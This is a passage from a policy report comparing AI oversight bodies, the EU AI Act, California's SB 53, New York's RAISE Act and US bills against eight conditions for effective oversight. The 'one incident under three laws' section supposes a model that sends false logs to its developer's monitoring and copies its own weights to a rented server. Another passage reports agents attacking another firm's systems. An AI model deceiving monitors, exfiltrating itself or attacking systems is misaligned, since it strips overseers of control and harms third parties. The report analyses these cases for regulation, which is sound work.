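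Ho and colleagues anticipated much of this. They thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but noted that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. They suggested that Britain's planned taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort. The taskforce instead became a national institute, which was quicker to set up but left Britain dependent on decisions in Washington.

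The next attempt may come through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. These checks would begin to fill the monitoring gap if governments gave the experts a right of entry, which the announcement does not mention.

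### Does trust work better than power?

The first argument for an advisory institute is that a company may show more to a friendly expert than to an inspector who can fine it. The company can share an unfinished model and admit that it doesn't understand a result, without having lawyers read every message first. Researchers may also prefer to work there, investigating models rather than enforcing rules. The staff the British institute has hired and the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found are decent evidence that this approach works. It was also running tests within months, when a regulator might still have been waiting for legislation.

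The institute's advice can also reach people who do have power. In late November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham responded quickly. He had the letter published, took its conclusion to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

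He responded to the letter by offering companies the institute's help with evaluations, but did not require them to accept it. The government had also put another £500 million into a group of programmes that includes frontier testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools and hospitals. More money will improve the tests, but companies can still decline them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. This is a little unfair to the British institute, which no company chose or funds. But the paper is right about the basic weakness, because companies still decide whether to give the institute access.

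Trust and legal power are also easier to combine than the argument implies. Britain's air accident investigators have a legal right to evidence but cannot punish anyone or ground a plane. They publish recommendations, and a separate regulator decides what to enforce. An AI institute could work the same way, with a legal right to examine models while a different body issues orders. Companies could not refuse an examination, but they would still be talking to people who had no power to fine them.

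A British law requiring companies to share their models with the government would have given Britain something to bargain with in September 2026, but it would not have fully solved the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI's own government would still have been asking them not to share their models. A company might have delayed its British launch, or hoped that Britain would not enforce the law.

The institutes can evaluate a model well once they have access to it, but unlike an aviation authority, they currently cannot require developers to provide that access or change the model. Several bills in the US Congress would give government evaluators legal powers.

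### The institutes against the eight conditions

| Condition | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly met. It tests unreleased models, but only by agreement, and it lost access for 17 days. | Partly met. Companies may share models up to 30 days before release. |
| Competence | Met. Its staff have found faults that developers had missed. | Doubtful. It has $10 million a year, has lost staff and has no permanent head. |
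| Authority to stop | Not met. | Not met. The White House has restricted access to models, but informally. |
| Independence | Mostly met. Public money pays for it, though it belongs to a ministry that also promotes AI. | Partly met. Developers don't control it, but its officials are moving closer to the White House. |
| Durability | Partly met. It has outlasted two changes of prime minister, but no law protects it. | Weak. The office survived a change of president, with a new remit. The reporting rule did not. |
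| Reach over rivals | Partly met. It tests models from several countries but cannot compel any developer. | Partly met, for the same reason. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Partly met. It publishes research and answers to ministers, but companies can keep some findings confidential. | Weak. It has stopped publishing its reports. |
| Ability to revise the rules | Met for its own tests. It has no rules to enforce. | Met for its own tests. The wider framework was still secret in September. |

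## Laws in force and bills before the US Congress

The British and American testing institutes can examine a model only if its developer agrees. But the European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring companies to assess their most capable models for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Only the EU law lets officials take a model off the market.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
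|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year for the main duties |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
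| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower law | Special protection for safety staff | The state's general labour law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
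| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No |

### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale.

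The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training.

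The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text updated in July 2026, requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to hand this over on request. Developers of free, open models are exempt from most of the paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

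A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out steps and deadlines for meeting these broad duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the duties.

The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's term for this is a "request", but a company that ignores one risks the same fine as for breaking the rules. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, puts that fine at up to 3% of global turnover. No fine or recall is publicly known from the first four months of enforcement.

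The law is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if the developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Purely internal use is exempt, except for models with systemic risk. The law would probably cover a powerful system that a company runs in its Paris office, but it may not cover one that researchers use only in San Francisco to design the next model, because nobody has put that system on the European market.

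### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out their risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and security for model weights, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. They must also publish a report on each new model by its release, with a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

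SB 53's most useful requirement is that a large developer must also follow its own framework. Before 2026 a company that broke its published safety policy risked only bad publicity, but now the attorney general can sue it. The company still writes the framework, though, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to remove any promise it might fail to keep, so the law could make frameworks vaguer as well as more reliable.

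This problem has already come up. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. No resulting penalty is publicly known.

SB 53 also covers models that only the company uses. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature. The state sees only what the company writes. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the versions lawmakers receive may leave out trade secrets. The office's first annual report on incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions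 Code*.

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Their employer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. It is unclear whether this would have helped Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 after a dispute over his contact with METR, because METR is a private group and isn't one of the listed recipients.

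New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the bill with text from California's law. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a California bill that contained a similar ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

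*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Large developers will pay for the office through a compulsory charge, and it will publish annual reports from 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

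The state penalties are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose this company sells a model in Europe and the United States. On Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers confirm that the model has been sending false logs to their monitoring software for three weeks and has copied its own weights to a rented server. They delete the copy that evening, and nobody has been harmed.

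| Law | First report due | Who receives it | What officials can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Thursday 4 February | The new office in New York | Seek a penalty if the report is late or false |
| EU AI Act, under the code of practice | Saturday 6 February | The Commission's AI Office | Evaluate the model, and require the company to fix or withdraw it |
| SB 53 | Tuesday 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | Pass the report to other authorities, including the attorney general |

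The false logs matter more than the stolen weights under the American laws, because both states count it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that increases catastrophic risk. In California, copied weights would count only if someone had died or been injured as a result. The company might argue that it owes the EU no report, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or major damage to property. That argument is harder to make for companies that signed the code, which gives them five days to report a model that copies its own weights.

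If the engineers miss the copy and on Wednesday it shuts down a hospital's computers, putting patients in danger, the company has 24 hours to alert the authorities in both states. Under the EU code, it has two days to report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. Neither state law would let officials order the company to switch the model off.

If the company had used the model only in its California laboratory, California would still require a report, but regulators in New York and the EU might never learn about it. If a manager called the false logs a software bug, a safety engineer could go to California's attorney general.

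OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. It was hard for outsiders to judge whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody was injured, so the duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. California keeps the reports confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

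### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes.

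In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal rules for frontier developers and overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. States would have kept a role in some enforcement, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

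Supporters of a single federal standard want to spare companies from conflicting state rules. OpenAI has proposed copying the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, a plan it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The differences between state laws are not much of a burden so far, because California's and New York's are nearly identical. A company that sends every incident report within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The case for a single standard would be stronger if 20 states each required a different test before release.

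Obernolte and Trahan turned the central part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July and limited its override of state laws to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. By December, the leading proposals in Congress would no longer override stronger state laws.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

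| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Approval needed for every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
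| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |

MONITOR and SAFE differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR makes a company wait for approval, so an overworked regulator would delay the release. A company whose model met the standards could go ahead under SAFE unless the commerce secretary stepped in. MONITOR is safer if the regulator is slow, but it puts more pressure on officials to approve models quickly.

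SAFE's pre-release requirements go further than the others'. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would close one of the largest gaps in the laws in force. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For example, a company could have to pay for the damage if its agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, even if nobody had told the agents to.

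SAFE is also the only proposal that addresses AI systems that help build their successors. The regulator could require a set level of human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. It could also limit how fast a company increases its capabilities or inputs such as computing power.

Inputs are easier to measure, but limiting them would only partly work. If the regulator froze the computing power for each training run at its 2026 level, better training methods alone would have the same effect as multiplying that computing power by 2.5 after one year and 6.25 after two, at the rate Bengio and colleagues estimated. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but the regulator would need tests that companies could not easily game.

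SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as powers to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, longer than Biden's 2023 order on reporting remained in force.

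All three proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

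The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as continued self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, and missing any of these deadlines would be embarrassing but not illegal.

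### Hassabis's watchdog

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with no established procedure to follow. The episode, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, showed that the government could stop a model without a new AI law, and that doing so could be arbitrary because Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

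Demis Hassabis called the freeze "a bit of a wake-up call" and in July published a plan for a permanent body. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would pay for the new body, and a board with an independent majority would run it. Its experts would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.

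At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

FINRA is a good model for the second stage but a poor one for the first. It has power over brokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join, and it can expel them. A voluntary body could do neither, so a company that expected to fail could stay away. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei instead wants a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft.

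### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together, without waiting for a regulator, risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is close to the standard example. If four companies with most of the market agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would go on paying $20 a month for older models, and no company would have to worry about losing them to a rival.

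Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors can't decide for itself that competition is bad for safety.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act in September 2026. The public statements they cite are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because several people can call for a slowdown without having agreed to one. The suit could still discourage cooperation, since even a company that expects to win may tell its staff to stop talking to competitors.

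Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies are unlikely to hurt customers by sharing a method for detecting false logs, but they might by agreeing on release dates. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing research, but it would offer much less protection to a joint pause.

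Existing law provides some ways around the antitrust problem. Competitors may lobby together for regulation, even if it would limit competition between them, so all four companies could ask Congress to impose a pause. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A government-supervised slowdown would be better for the public than a private one, because the companies could not use it as cover for raising prices.

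### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

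The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under existing law. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous hacking ability and then skips the test, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It can also compel a company to hand over internal documents, which the government's testing center cannot do.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts 20 years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on privacy. Such an order could make a safety promise much harder to abandon than one in a framework that the company can rewrite at any time.

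This approach could punish the companies that disclose the most, because a company that promises little has little to be deceptive about. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Consumer protection law also works mainly after a product has reached customers, so it is poorly suited to a model that is still inside the laboratory.

### Objections to regulation

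Obernolte wants rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The laws in force do little to slow companies down, because none makes them wait for permission and most of the American duties don't apply to smaller developers. The worry about innovation is more reasonable for MONITOR. If approval took a month and a model would earn $1 billion in that time, each review would delay up to $1 billion in sales and any good the model would have done. But if a dangerous release would cause $100 billion of harm and the review would catch half of the dangerous models, the delay would be worth it for any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

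Foreign rivals might also take the lead while American companies wait. The EU's law and Hassabis's plan deal with this partly by regulating any company that enters the market, whatever its nationality. That works for a Chinese company with European customers, but a laboratory that gives its model away and has no business in Europe has little reason to fear a fine. The effect of a short review is easier to estimate. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. A 30-day review would therefore use up only part of that lead, while a six-month pause by American companies alone could use up nearly all of it.

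A different concern is that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

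Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had openly supported since June. That is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but the threshold would still be hard to meet. An official who suspected a model was dangerous would have to show that a disaster was imminent, and by then it might be too late to prevent it.

The draft would also let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. New York's compulsory charge is better because developers pay for the office but can't replace it with a more lenient one. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to look closely at who appoints and funds an overseer, but a weaker reason to have no law, since companies would then write all the rules.

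Rules also become outdated, and a computing threshold does so quickly as training becomes more efficient. The EU can adjust its threshold without passing a new law, and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. California's technology department must recommend updates each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. California's $500 million revenue threshold could fail even sooner, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties under the state's law, such as reporting incidents.

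### The laws and bills against the eight conditions

The last column assumes that Congress passes the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The three US proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly met. The Commission can demand access, but models used only abroad may escape. | Partly met. Officials rely on reports that companies write. | SAFE would meet it by placing evaluators inside companies. The others would depend on outside testers. |
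| Competence | Unproven. The Commission can hire experts but has no public record of finding a fault. | Weak so far. California uses its emergency office, and New York's office is new. | Would depend on money. The Great American AI Act would have given the federal testing center $100 million a year, ten times its budget. |
| Authority to stop | Met in law, with no known use. | Not met. | Would be met by all three. |
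| Independence | Met. Developers do not choose or dismiss the officials. | Mostly met. New York's developers pay for the office but can't choose its staff. | Would depend on who chooses and pays the outside testers. |
| Durability | Mostly met. Weakening the law takes a vote of the European Parliament and member governments. | Partly met. Congress could override both laws. | Would be better than an executive order, but a later Congress could repeal the law or cut its funding. |
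| Reach over rivals | Partly met. It covers any developer on the European market. | Partly met. Companies with low revenue escape the main duties. | Would cover American developers. Foreign open models would be harder to control. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Mostly met. Companies can challenge fines in court. | Partly met. Courts can review penalties, but incident reports stay secret. | SAFE's sponsors promise due process. The details are unsettled. |
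| Ability to revise the rules | Mostly met. The Commission can change the computing threshold itself. | Mixed. New York's office can write rules, while California needs a new law. | SAFE would let the regulator set and update standards. FRONTIER would have no binding standards to update. |
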